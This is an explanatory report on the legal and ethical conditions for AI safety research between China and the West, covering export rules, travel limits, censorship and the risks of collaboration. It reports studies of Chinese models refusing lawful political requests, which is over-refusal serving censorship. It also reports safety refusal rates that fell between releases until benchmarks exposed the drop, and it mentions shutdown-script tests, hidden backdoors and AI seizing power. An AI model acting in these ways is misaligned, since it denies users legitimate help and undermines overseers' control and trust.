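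The certificate is for a particular course or project, so a student who changes topic or adds a new technique may need another one. Officials assess the applicant's background and the proposed research. They don't give the student a list of permitted co-authors, and approval doesn't exempt anyone from American or Chinese export rules.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Some companies have restrictions that go beyond the law. Anthropic already excluded users in China, but Chinese companies got around this through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to any company majority-owned by entities from countries such as China (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms*, 2025). It justified the change in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) by arguing that Chinese law can force such companies to share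 data or help the intelligence services wherever they operate.

The rule is based on ownership, so a Chinese citizen at a British university can use Claude but Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore can't. As written, it also excludes a Chinese-owned group that wants to test Claude for safety.

The announcement, which listed China among "adversarial nations", helped drive away at least one researcher. Yao Shunyu, a physicist from China who worked on Anthropic's models, left for Google DeepMind that same month. In a blog post, Yao attributed about 40% of the decision to disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China, and added that most people at the company would probably disagree with them too. Yao did not explain the other 60% in detail. Since DeepMind is also a Western company, Anthropic lost a researcher but China didn't gain one. (Another researcher called Yao Shunyu did move to China,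 from OpenAI to Tencent.)

### The NeurIPS mistake

In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, briefly barred many more Chinese researchers than the law required. Its new handbook, published on 23 March according to Caixin Global (2026), made submissions conditional on compliance with US sanctions. The handbook linked to a database that included the Entity List and a list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. This would have excluded researchers at Tencent and Huawei, who regularly present work at the conference.

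Two days later the China Computer Federation told Chinese researchers not to submit papers or review for the conference. The China Association for Science and Technology accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). The association also stopped taking applications for funding to attend (The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*). Jiang Nan, a professor at the University of Illinois, also protested by declining to review for the first time since 2020.

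NeurIPS apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only "Specially Designated Nationals" (people and organisations under the US Treasury's strictest sanctions) and anyone who represents or is affiliated with them. Being on the Entity List does not by itself exclude anyone. The Transmitter quotes the organisers as saying that this matches their earlier practice and that of other international conferences.

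### Chinese limits on travel

Some leading AI specialists in China need official permission to go abroad. Such limits used to apply mainly to executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some top academics. Since early 2026 they have also applied to some staff of private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). By late September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips.

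The reports rely on unnamed sources and don't describe a general ban. 黃 (2026) points out in *怕都跑去美國？* that outsiders don't seem to know how many people are on the list or whether all their families face the same rule. Bloomberg's sources expect the list to grow. Officials became more worried after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

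These limits complicate safety dialogues because the people senior enough to change a company's release policy are also the most likely to need permission to attend. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious specialists may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving.

A separate regulation, which Premier Li Qiang signed in July, took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Under Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other national bodies can bar citizens from leaving China if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for this ban, though exit bans for the other offences it lists last from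 six months to three years. Officials must give written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that this power can be used only if there is an actual violation, not merely because of a person's job or employer. But the older Exit and Entry Administration Law already lets national authorities stop someone they think may endanger national security, without having to prove a breach of export rules. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, also warns in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". As of 6 November, Timewell (2026), a Japanese company, had found no detailed rules for using the new power and no reported cases.

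### Espionage, secrets and data

China's 2023 revision of its Counter-Espionage Law extended the definition of spying beyond state secrets to other documents and data that concern national security and interests. The law doesn't define these precisely. A foreign analyst who collects published standards is probably safe, but one who asks a contact for an unpublished draft takes a greater risk, and so does the contact. Under the State Secrets Law, people whose work involves secrets need permission to travel abroad, and can remain under restrictions for a time after they leave the job.

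Foreigners also have some reason to be cautious about visiting China. Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan province on 3 June 2026. The US government considers the detention improper, while the Chinese government says Min Zin was suspected of breaking Chinese law. No public facts connect the case to AI. Under the new exit and entry regulation, immigration officials can also ask travellers for electronic data to verify their identity and reason for travel. Institutions are responsible for the accuracy of the invitations they issue.

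The data laws are easier to work with. Organisations need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and separate rules cover personal information. Since March 2024, however, data from academic cooperation has been exempt from the main transfer procedures if it contains neither. Scores on a public AI safety benchmark should therefore be easy to share. Logs of real chatbot conversations would be more useful for studying misuse, but they are full of personal information.

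Enforcement can affect AI companies directly. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China was examining DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by InternetUA.

### The draft export controls on AI models

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies can't export at all or can export only with a licence. The 2025 revision, available in English in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), added battery technologies. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed 40 more additions, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

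The table combines details from two 2026 articles: AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* and, from Chan Ho-Him of the Associated Press, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

| Treatment in the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| No export | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents designed for defence, critical infrastructure or similarly sensitive settings |
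| Restricted export | Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities |
| Simplified licence | Exports of open-source technology; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
| No control | Access through a website, app or programming interface; technology already public through papers or open-source releases |

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft was published, without waiting for the final rules. The commerce ministry says the aims include keeping AI under human control and preventing misuse, such as AI that writes and changes malicious software by itself. China also has a commercial and strategic interest in keeping its best technology.

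Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. The preview of Tencent's Hy4 has 770 billion and would be restricted only if it met the test for abilities. Size is a poor measure of danger, though. Weights that are already public are exempt, but the treatment of new open-weight releases is less clear. The mention of a simplified licence suggests that a company may need approval before it publishes a restricted model for the first time. In July, leaders of Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society that they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

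For safety testers, the most important distinction is between using a model and receiving a copy. A foreign institute could test an unreleased Chinese model through the developer's interface without triggering these controls. If it wanted the weights to test whether retraining removes the safeguards, the developer might need a licence to share them. A Chinese employee who sent them without a required licence could face an exit ban as well as penalties under export law.

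### Sanctions on think tanks, and the K visa

China has also sanctioned foreign institutions that study it. In March 2021, in retaliation for Western sanctions on Chinese officials, it barred the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin and several European politicians and scholars from travelling to China or doing business there. An analyst who joins a sanctioned institute may lose the chance to do interviews in China, which are a large part of such an analyst's value.

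Other measures are narrower. On 29 June 2026, China's commerce ministry put Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies and 19 other Japanese organisations on an export control list, according to Sinocism (2026). Exporters can't send them goods with both civilian and military uses without special permission. Like the American Entity List, the listing doesn't in itself forbid conversations or joint publications.

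China has made it easier for foreign scientists to enter. The K visa offers young science and technology specialists longer stays and more flexibility, and applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer. A foreign engineer could therefore enter the country and then look for safety work at a company or university.

### How many researchers stay abroad

The best-known figures come from MacroPolo, a former American think tank on the Chinese economy. It studied researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, whom it considered roughly the top fifth of the field, and defined their country of origin as the one where they took their first degree.

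| Share of these researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

Assuming nearly everyone working in China had also studied there, the share of Chinese graduates who stayed in the country or returned rose from about 38% (11 of 29) to about 60% (28 of 47). But Sheehan and a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, so the rise doesn't mean that Chinese researchers were leaving America in large numbers.

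The more important change seems to be that fewer people leave China at all. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's researchers found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Strict visa rules probably affect this younger group more than established researchers in California, who often have permanent residence.

These counts cover AI as a whole, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent for safety researchers. They also predate the 2026 travel limits, which could keep senior people in China while encouraging younger ones to leave before they become important enough to need permission to travel.

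### An example: from Britain to Beijing to Washington

Lin, a hypothetical Chinese citizen, wants to study AI safety at a British university. Before applying for a student visa, she needs a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. She describes her project as research on how AI agents respond to shutdown commands, and officials approve it.

In Lin's second year, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of AI proposes a joint paper. Lin asks her university whether her certificate covers the new work, because a different topic or technique could require another application. The Entity List doesn't stop her from writing the paper, since both teams intend to publish everything. The list would matter if she sent the academy American hardware, or unpublished code from an internship at an American company. If her supervisor has a Pentagon grant, the university may want to review the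 partnership even though she has no American funding herself.

The two teams plan to test Claude and a Chinese model. Lin can run the Claude tests in Britain, but Anthropic's terms bar her co-author from using it in Beijing. They choose a Chinese model whose weights are already public, which keeps them outside the draft export controls. If the academy offered Lin a private copy of an unreleased model, she would need to ask whether the transfer was licensed. The academy can send benchmark scores fairly easily, but not users' conversations.

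They submit the paper to NeurIPS. The academy can take part despite being on the Entity List, though the mistaken March 2026 handbook would have excluded it. Lin then flies home to see her parents. As a doctoral student, she is probably not among the AI staff who need permission to travel, and the new exit ban applies to people who break export or technology-trade rules. She still has good reason not to carry confidential files, because officials can ask to see electronic data.

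After her doctorate, Lin looks for work in Washington. If her first degree is from Beihang University, which has close military ties, the 2020 proclamation could block a visa for a research visit. The proclamation doesn't cover the H-1B, so she may still be able to take a permanent job, and a university centre such as CSET could hire her without competing for a limited number of visas. But she couldn't take a government post that requires a clearance until she became an American citizen. She would then lose her Chinese citizenship, and with it most chances of advising a ministry in Beijing.

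Investigators would probably ask about the paper when she applied for the clearance, perhaps ten years after she wrote it. The paper was legal, but she would need to explain what she exchanged with the academy and who paid for the work. It would help if she had kept the university's approval, the early drafts and a written plan to publish the results.

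## Ethical questions about taking part

An engineer in Hangzhou can legally improve a model that the police also use, and a researcher in London can legally publish a filter design that a censor could copy, but whether they should is an ethical question. People considering work in this field mostly disagree about whether to join a company that also does harm, who benefits when a model becomes easier to control, which institutions to work with, and what foreigners owe their Chinese colleagues. All but the last of these questions also come up at American companies.

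### Safety work at a company that also does harm

The usual case for taking such a job has three premises:

1. The work makes the company's models safer.
2. Much of the improvement wouldn't happen without this particular person.
3. The person adds less harm than good.

The first premise is often true of safeguards against misuse, because outsiders can measure their effect. It is less certain for work that also improves the product. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and sells better, so making it more reliable may also speed up the company's next, more powerful model. 80,000 Hours warns that someone at a Chinese AI company "might simply accelerate the technology", and that some policy jobs seem to benefit the world but mostly help the company succeed.

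*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more critical of leading AI companies in general. It argues that none of them has a workable plan for AI smarter than people, that one more researcher would hardly improve the odds, and that a confidentiality agreement may keep the researcher from sharing any discovery. This is a serious objection to joining a company to solve the problem of superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to a job testing whether this year's open-weight model helps people make a nerve agent, because that job can succeed even if nobody solves the larger problem.

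The second premise is about an action's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without the action. In an invented example, a safety engineer's work produces 10 units of benefit and 4 units of harm, but half of the harm would have happened anyway.

| | 80% of the benefit is additional | 10% of the benefit is additional |
|---|---|---|
| Additional benefit | 8 | 1 |
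| Additional harm | 2 | 2 |
| Net effect | +6 | −1 |

The engineer does the same work in both columns, but the share that someone else would have done differs. The 80% figure might fit the only person at a small company who can test for biological risks, while the 10% figure might fit one of many good applicants to a company whose regulator already expects it to have a safety team. With these numbers, the job does more good than harm only if more than 20% of the benefit is additional. Government pressure on Chinese companies in late 2026 probably pushed many ordinary safety jobs towards the lower figure, because the companies would have filled them anyway.

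People also use this reasoning to excuse harm, on the grounds that somebody else would do it if they didn't. MacAskill's *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014) includes this "replaceability" argument in a case for taking lucrative careers to fund donations to charity, and considers objections based on harm and personal integrity. 80,000 Hours once used the argument as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs, but backed away from this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), where it admitted that people had been misusing the idea.

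The replaceability argument, that someone else would have done the work anyway, applies to the good a person does as well as the harm. If another engineer would have sped up the product, another might also have built the safeguard. The good may still be harder to replace, because safety specialists are scarcer than programmers. A company that can't find one may drop the safety work and launch the product on time.

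The third premise is hardest to defend at a company that sells surveillance. 80,000 Hours lists SenseTime among Chinese companies that may have relevant safety jobs. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sihao Huang, a technology policy researcher then at the RAND think tank, described SenseTime products that use clothing or gait to follow a person from camera to camera across a city without seeing their face. Chinese cities and police departments buy such systems. Making them more accurate may prevent some mistaken arrests, but it also makes dissidents easier to find.

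The connection to surveillance is less direct at a company that builds general-purpose models. According to *Red Lines*, SenseTime and the voice-recognition company iFLYTEK have improved their products with DeepSeek-R1 and other models. An engineer at DeepSeek therefore contributes a little to surveillance even if the company has no police customers, as may anyone who writes widely used open-source software.

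Even if a job clearly does more good than harm overall, taking it may not be justified. Someone who knowingly helps with a wrong shares responsibility for it, even if it would have happened anyway. A getaway driver, for example, is still partly responsible for a robbery if another driver was available. Complicity comes in degrees. A compliance employee who writes the list of political questions that a chatbot must refuse takes part in censorship directly. A colleague who tests the same chatbot for advice on poisons does not, although both have the same employer and may use the same software.

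The sum also combines effects on different people. If the police use a company's cameras to find and detain a Uyghur family, a slightly lower risk of a pandemic for everyone else doesn't compensate that family. Under most theories of rights, some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm overall. A defender of the job can reply that refusing it may also lead to deaths, if a badly tested model later helps someone make a weapon. This is a good defense of the tester, who doesn't violate anyone's rights, but not of the person who builds the tracking system, because rights exist partly to stop people from harming a few for the benefit of many.

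The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a more personal objection with the story of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but could get a job in a laboratory that develops them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and develop the weapons faster. Williams thought that deciding only by comparing these outcomes ignores George's integrity, because it gives his deepest convictions no special weight in his own decision.

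A good salary and friendly colleagues can also make an employer's decisions look more reasonable over time. This is a practical danger because the employee is the one who estimates whether the additional benefit is 80% or 10%. An employee can partly guard against this by listing reasons to leave before starting the job, such as a police contract or a cancelled safety test, and giving the list to a friend outside the company.

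Most of this applies equally to jobs at OpenAI or Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, which is mainly about American employers, also warns of substantial harm and of roles people should probably avoid. In either country, a job improving a system that tracks dissidents does not seem defensible, but a job testing or safeguarding general-purpose models does if the applicant can name something important that wouldn't happen without them.

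### Who benefits from a controllable model

A developer can train a chatbot to refuse instructions for making a nerve agent, then use the same technique to make it refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) conclude that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. They argue that the methods work for almost any goal, that whoever controls the model chooses the goal, and that some of those people want to control what others can know. Their examples from China come mostly from press reports.

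| Method | Use for safety | Reported use for censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Remove unsafe material | Companies remove politically forbidden material; the *People's Daily* developed a "mainstream values corpus" |
| Training the model to refuse | Decline requests for help with weapons | The regulator wants a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that models must refuse, about half of them political |
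| Filtering the answers | Block dangerous instructions | The chatbot Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

Studies of the models themselves support this account. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap in refusals was much smaller for 30 less sensitive topics, so most of it can't be explained by the Chinese models being less capable or more cautious in general.

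Seven of those nine models dated from 2023 and the other two from 2025, but newer models behave similarly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models to help with lawful, peaceful political activities and changed only the place names and the name of the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China and 24.0% of those set in a foreign country. Four American models refused 22.9% and 0%, respectively. The American models' refusals suggest that some of the caution about China has causes other than Beijing's rules, perhaps concern for users who could get into trouble.

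The Chinese models also refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests to express support. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism. Preventing physical harm would not require blocking a peaceful rally in favour of the government.

Neither study proves that regulation caused the refusals. Pan and Xu find that a Chinese model released before the 2023 rules on generative AI took effect refused much less often than later ones, but that is only one model. Since the rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values", deliberate training and filtering are still the most likely explanation.

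Part of the political training is in the weights, so it remains in downloaded copies. *Red Lines* cites tests in which CAISI ran Chinese models on its own computers. When tested in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3% on a measure of how much its answers repeated Party talking points, and a version released four months later scored 25.7%. These results are too few to support the conclusion in *Red Lines* that political alignment deepens with every new model.

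The line between safety and censorship is sometimes unclear. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats censorship as refusal tied explicitly to suppressing politically sensitive content. This definition fits a refusal to answer a question about Tiananmen, but it fits less well when a model refuses to help organise a large protest, because the developer can claim to be preventing violence. It also leaves out answers that mislead by omission.

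The next step in the argument is that such control strengthens an authoritarian government. The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined records of local unrest in China, police purchases of facial recognition technology, and software registrations by AI companies. It found that police bought more of the technology after unrest.

To test whether police use of facial recognition reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but doesn't depend on the police. Weather that favours protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other parts of government had no such effect. Two years after a company's first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some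 of these were for commercial customers, which makes it hard to help only the harmless part of such a business.

The study by Beraja and colleagues supports the premise that AI can entrench a government, though they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. The link to alignment research is still mostly an inference, because facial recognition is a different technology from chatbots, and the effects of facial recognition can't show how much a paper on model refusals helps a censor.

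One objection is that censors don't need alignment research. China blocks foreign chatbots, and the refusal rates above show that its companies can already censor their own, so another ordinary paper on refusals would probably add little to that ability. A method for making safeguards survive retraining, which open-weight models badly need, is a harder case. At present, people who download a Chinese model can retrain it to remove the censorship, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. A method that stopped them from removing safeguards against weapons advice might also stop them from removing the censorship.

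A second objection is that AI nobody can control would be worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe this as a dilemma in *Misalignment or misuse?*, which concerns future AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Such an AI may take power for itself if its goals differ from those of its makers, but if it does what they want, they may use it to take power over everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment methods plausibly increase the danger of this kind of misuse, though they argue that some approaches could avoid the trade-off and that good governance is essential.

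How someone weighs these dangers in China depends largely on whether they think a permanent loss of control is more likely than a permanent dictatorship. But much useful work can go ahead without settling that question. Testing whether a model rewrites its shutdown script is almost no help to a censor, although a more precise classifier of forbidden topics would help a good deal. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, and they call for standard tests of censorship, more disclosure, and competition between models so that users have alternatives. A safety group could start by publishing a model's political refusals separately from its refusals to help with weapons, so that censorship isn't hidden in a high "safety" score.

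American companies face the same problem. Ball and Hackemann's examples include Elon Musk's changes to the chatbot Grok to fit his own views, and pressure from the Trump administration to remove instructions about diversity. Chinese state media also influence American models through training data, which can happen without the developers intending it. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, names OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus as examples.

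### Institutions with military or police ties

*Red Lines*, by Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the strongest case against collaboration. Coefficient Giving, which also supports AI safety work, funded the paper. Remler argues that the most serious risks of Chinese AI come from the Communist Party's control over it, and calls those who favour cooperation on safety "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses the subject.

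| Premise | Evidence in *Red Lines* | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies can't refuse the state | A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work | This applies to every Chinese institution, so it doesn't show which ones are worse partners |
| Civilian AI reaches the army | Purchasing records show growing military use of Alibaba and DeepSeek models | The army can download open models without a foreign partner, and gains little from a safeguard against poison recipes |
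| China uses "AI safety" to strengthen the Party | Its rules combine safety tests with political requirements | Official texts now also treat loss of control as a danger in its own right |
| The best policies weaken Chinese AI as a whole | More capable models increase every kind of risk | Released models stay in use, and weak safeguards on them endanger Americans too |

People who disagree with Remler about collaboration often agree about competition. Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, wants the United States to tighten its chip controls and to talk to Chinese regulators about keeping the most powerful hacking models out of general circulation. Sihao Huang likewise favours keeping an American lead while talking to China. Huang points out that during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on verifying nuclear tests, and that Washington tried to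 share locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. As Huang accepts, the comparison is imperfect, since some safety research makes AI more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

*Red Lines* also contains evidence in favor of working on Chinese models. On a test of harmful biology questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's Hunyuan models fell from 98% to 6% between releases, and that of ByteDance's Doubao models fell from 96% to 7%. Both rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop. Remler sees this as a sign that the companies adjust their safeguards to match published scores. The recovery still suggests that outside testing can get dangerous models fixed, which protects Americans as much as anyone else.

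The subject of a project therefore matters as well as the partner. Remler writes that armed forces adopt AI slowly partly because they must learn to trust it and manage its failures. Research that makes agents reliable in unfamiliar conditions could help the Chinese army do this, while a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests would not.

Foreign researchers can check a possible partner's ties in several ways:

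- **Purchasing records.** CSET used military procurement data to trace suppliers, and Beraja and colleagues found police purchases mainly in finance ministry records. In CSET's data, 70% of the entities that won AI contracts in 2023 and 2024 were non-traditional suppliers that reported no state ownership, so private ownership is little reassurance.
- **Patents and papers.** Beihang University, an important research partner of the army, has filed patents that use DeepSeek to improve decisions by drone swarms. Co-authors and funding notes can reveal similar links.
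- **Government lists.** The Entity List and similar lists show which organisations a government distrusts, but they miss new companies.
- **Direct questions.** A partner should be able to explain who pays for the project, who will receive the results and where the data came from.

No check can rule out a secret contract or a later demand from the state. Researchers should therefore assume that anything they share could reach the army, and ask whether they would accept that. This is often acceptable for a published paper, which the army could read anyway. Unpublished code and private advice call for much more caution. The closeness of the tie also matters. A large university may do military research in one department and nothing comparable in another, but a project that the police fund or that uses surveillance data is directly tied to policing or surveillance.

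A ban on every institution with military ties would also exclude leading American companies. *Red Lines* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped with targeting in Iran in 2026, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A Chinese safety researcher could reasonably hesitate to work with Anthropic for this reason. Someone may still think that American forces answer to courts and voters in a way that Chinese forces don't, but their objection is then to unaccountable power, and military ties are only one sign of it.

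### What foreign partners owe Chinese colleagues

A joint project can expose a Chinese researcher to dangers that a foreign partner doesn't share. If a conversation strays into an unpublished government draft, the foreign partner may lose access to China, while the Chinese colleague may lose their job, permission to travel or even their freedom. The foreign partner helps create this risk and benefits from the work, and so owes the colleague some care.

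Chinese researchers can also come under suspicion abroad, even in jobs that involve no secrets. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, targeted economic espionage but also led to charges against academics over their ties to China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A Chinese researcher may therefore have to defend the same project to officials in both China and the United States.

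Chinese colleagues are adults who know their own country better than foreigners do, which is a good reason to let them decide whether to take part. To make that decision, they need to know beforehand who is paying, who else will attend and what the partners intend to publish. A colleague who was willing to speak at a university seminar may reconsider on learning that an American defence agency is paying for it.

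For the same reason, foreign partners shouldn't ask for confidential drafts, or quote private remarks without permission, even flattering ones. They should let a colleague withdraw without giving a reason, because the reason may itself be sensitive. They should also ask whether the colleague wants to be named. Anonymity is safer, but it hurts a young academic whose promotion depends on publications, so the foreign partner shouldn't make that choice alone.

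Caution can easily lead organisers to exclude Chinese researchers. An organiser who stops inviting them "for their own protection" denies them the chance to weigh the risk themselves, and also avoids awkward questions. It is usually better to offer a safer way to take part, such as a public session or a paper based only on published data.

China's intelligence law, which some people cite to defend suspicion based on nationality, is a reason to protect secrets, but it doesn't show what any particular person has done or would do. A company can restrict its model weights to the few people who need them, whatever their nationality, and monitor everyone with access. This also guards against spies who aren't Chinese nationals. General distrust of people from China would exclude some of those who understand the problem best, including Sihao Huang, who comes from Guangzhou and has worked on American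 semiconductor policy.

If a colleague comes under suspicion, former collaborators can confirm what the work involved and hand over the records. Institutions can also pay for a legal defence, as MIT did for Chen. Neither can do much about a case in China, where a public campaign by foreigners might make matters worse, so they should ask the family or a lawyer before speaking out.

These duties can conflict with the need to check for military ties. A Chinese researcher may be unable to discuss a laboratory's other contracts, and pressing for an answer could endanger them. The foreign partner should accept the silence without treating it as proof of guilt, then decide whether the project would still be acceptable if the worst plausible answer were true.

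## How well-meant work can cause harm

A researcher can take a defensible job, check a partner's military ties and treat Chinese colleagues fairly, and still leave the field worse off. 80,000 Hours warns that people working on large, neglected problems, among which it includes coordination between China and the West on AI, can easily do damage by accident. They may act alone when they should have asked others, do research that strengthens the systems it was meant to make safer, introduce an idea badly, provoke a political backlash, or reassure people without good reason. One recent case of backlash is well documented, but the evidence for the other harms is mostly theory, small examples and cases from other fields.

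### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 people who all want a safer world each have a copy of an unpublished Chinese draft rule on dangerous AI models. Publishing the draft would do harm, because officials would stop showing drafts to outsiders. Nineteen of the people see this and keep quiet, but the twentieth misjudges the effect and posts the text, which the others can't undo.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the person who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value.

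If each of n people independently mistakes a harmful act for a good one with probability p, the chance that all of them get it right is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05 and n = 20, this comes to 64%. A group of 20 whose members are each right 95% of the time will therefore do the harmful thing more often than not, even though no member is selfish or biased.

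In Bostrom and colleagues' model of where p might come from, each person's estimate of an act's value is its true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. An act with a true value of −1 then looks good to about 16% of people, so in a group of four, the chance that at least one goes ahead is roughly even. Fewer people mistake a disastrous act for a good one, so the curse mostly produces moderately bad acts.

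A clear historical example is from 1859, when Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, released about two dozen rabbits to hunt. Plenty of other people could have done the same. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives the more recent example of a single team that synthesised the horsepox virus and published its genome, when other researchers might have held back for biosecurity reasons.

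Nobody seems to have documented an equally clear case in Chinese AI safety. The NeurIPS handbook of March 2026 shows how far one organisation's mistake can spread, but that mistake was a legal misunderstanding that the organisers soon corrected.

The 64% figure also depends on people making their mistakes independently, but in a small field they read the same newsletters and consult the same few experts. If all 20 shared every error, they would behave like one person and the chance would be only 5%, but nobody in the group would notice the mistake. The true figure for a real group is probably between the two.

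The same arithmetic applies to wrongly blocking a good act. If all 20 people must approve the act, and each wrongly rejects it 5% of the time, at least one person will block it 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count such cases as part of the unilateralist's curse, and give the UN Security Council veto as an example. The table compares four rules the group could use to decide, assuming independent errors and a 5% error rate in both directions.

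| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 64% | Almost never |
| Two colleagues, chosen in advance, must agree | About 0.25% | Almost never |
| A majority must agree | Almost never | Almost never |
| Everyone must agree | Almost never | 64% |

Asking two colleagues before acting is more practical than a majority vote and nearly as good. A vote requires people to know who else could act and to discuss the question openly, which may be impossible if the information is itself dangerous or if some of the group live in Beijing and can't speak freely. It matters that the person chooses the colleagues before knowing what they think, because someone who keeps asking until two people agree raises the chance of a harmful act from 0.25% to about 7.5%.

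A person who can't consult anybody can still ask what the act would be worth if everyone else who could do it had already decided against it. This usually means requiring a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, if only one person can act, they should go ahead when they estimate the value to be above zero, but if four people can, each should require an estimate of at least 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to their paper, adds that the unilateralist's curse mainly affects people who don't allow for their own fallibility, though many wrongly think it affects everyone.

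A whole field can also agree to wait. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February.

### Capability spillover

Capability spillover happens when safety work also makes AI systems more powerful or speeds up their development. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers people prefer. This makes harmful answers rarer, but it also makes chatbots much more useful and therefore more profitable.

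Joint projects between rivals add further risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four. A project could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, or help the rival in particular. It could reveal sensitive information about something other than AI, such as weak points in a power grid. It could also let a partner do deliberate damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table shows how these risks apply to the four research areas the paper discusses.

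| Area | Example | What could leak | A way to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Details of a data centre's hardware and security | Check only facts agreed in advance, and develop the tools in public |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Very little, since the partners write down what they both know | Leave out detailed national security practices |
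| Infrastructure | Shared computers or testing software | Computing power that could also train more capable models | Share general testing software first |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking skills | Methods for getting the best performance out of a model | Start with subjects such as false or biased answers |

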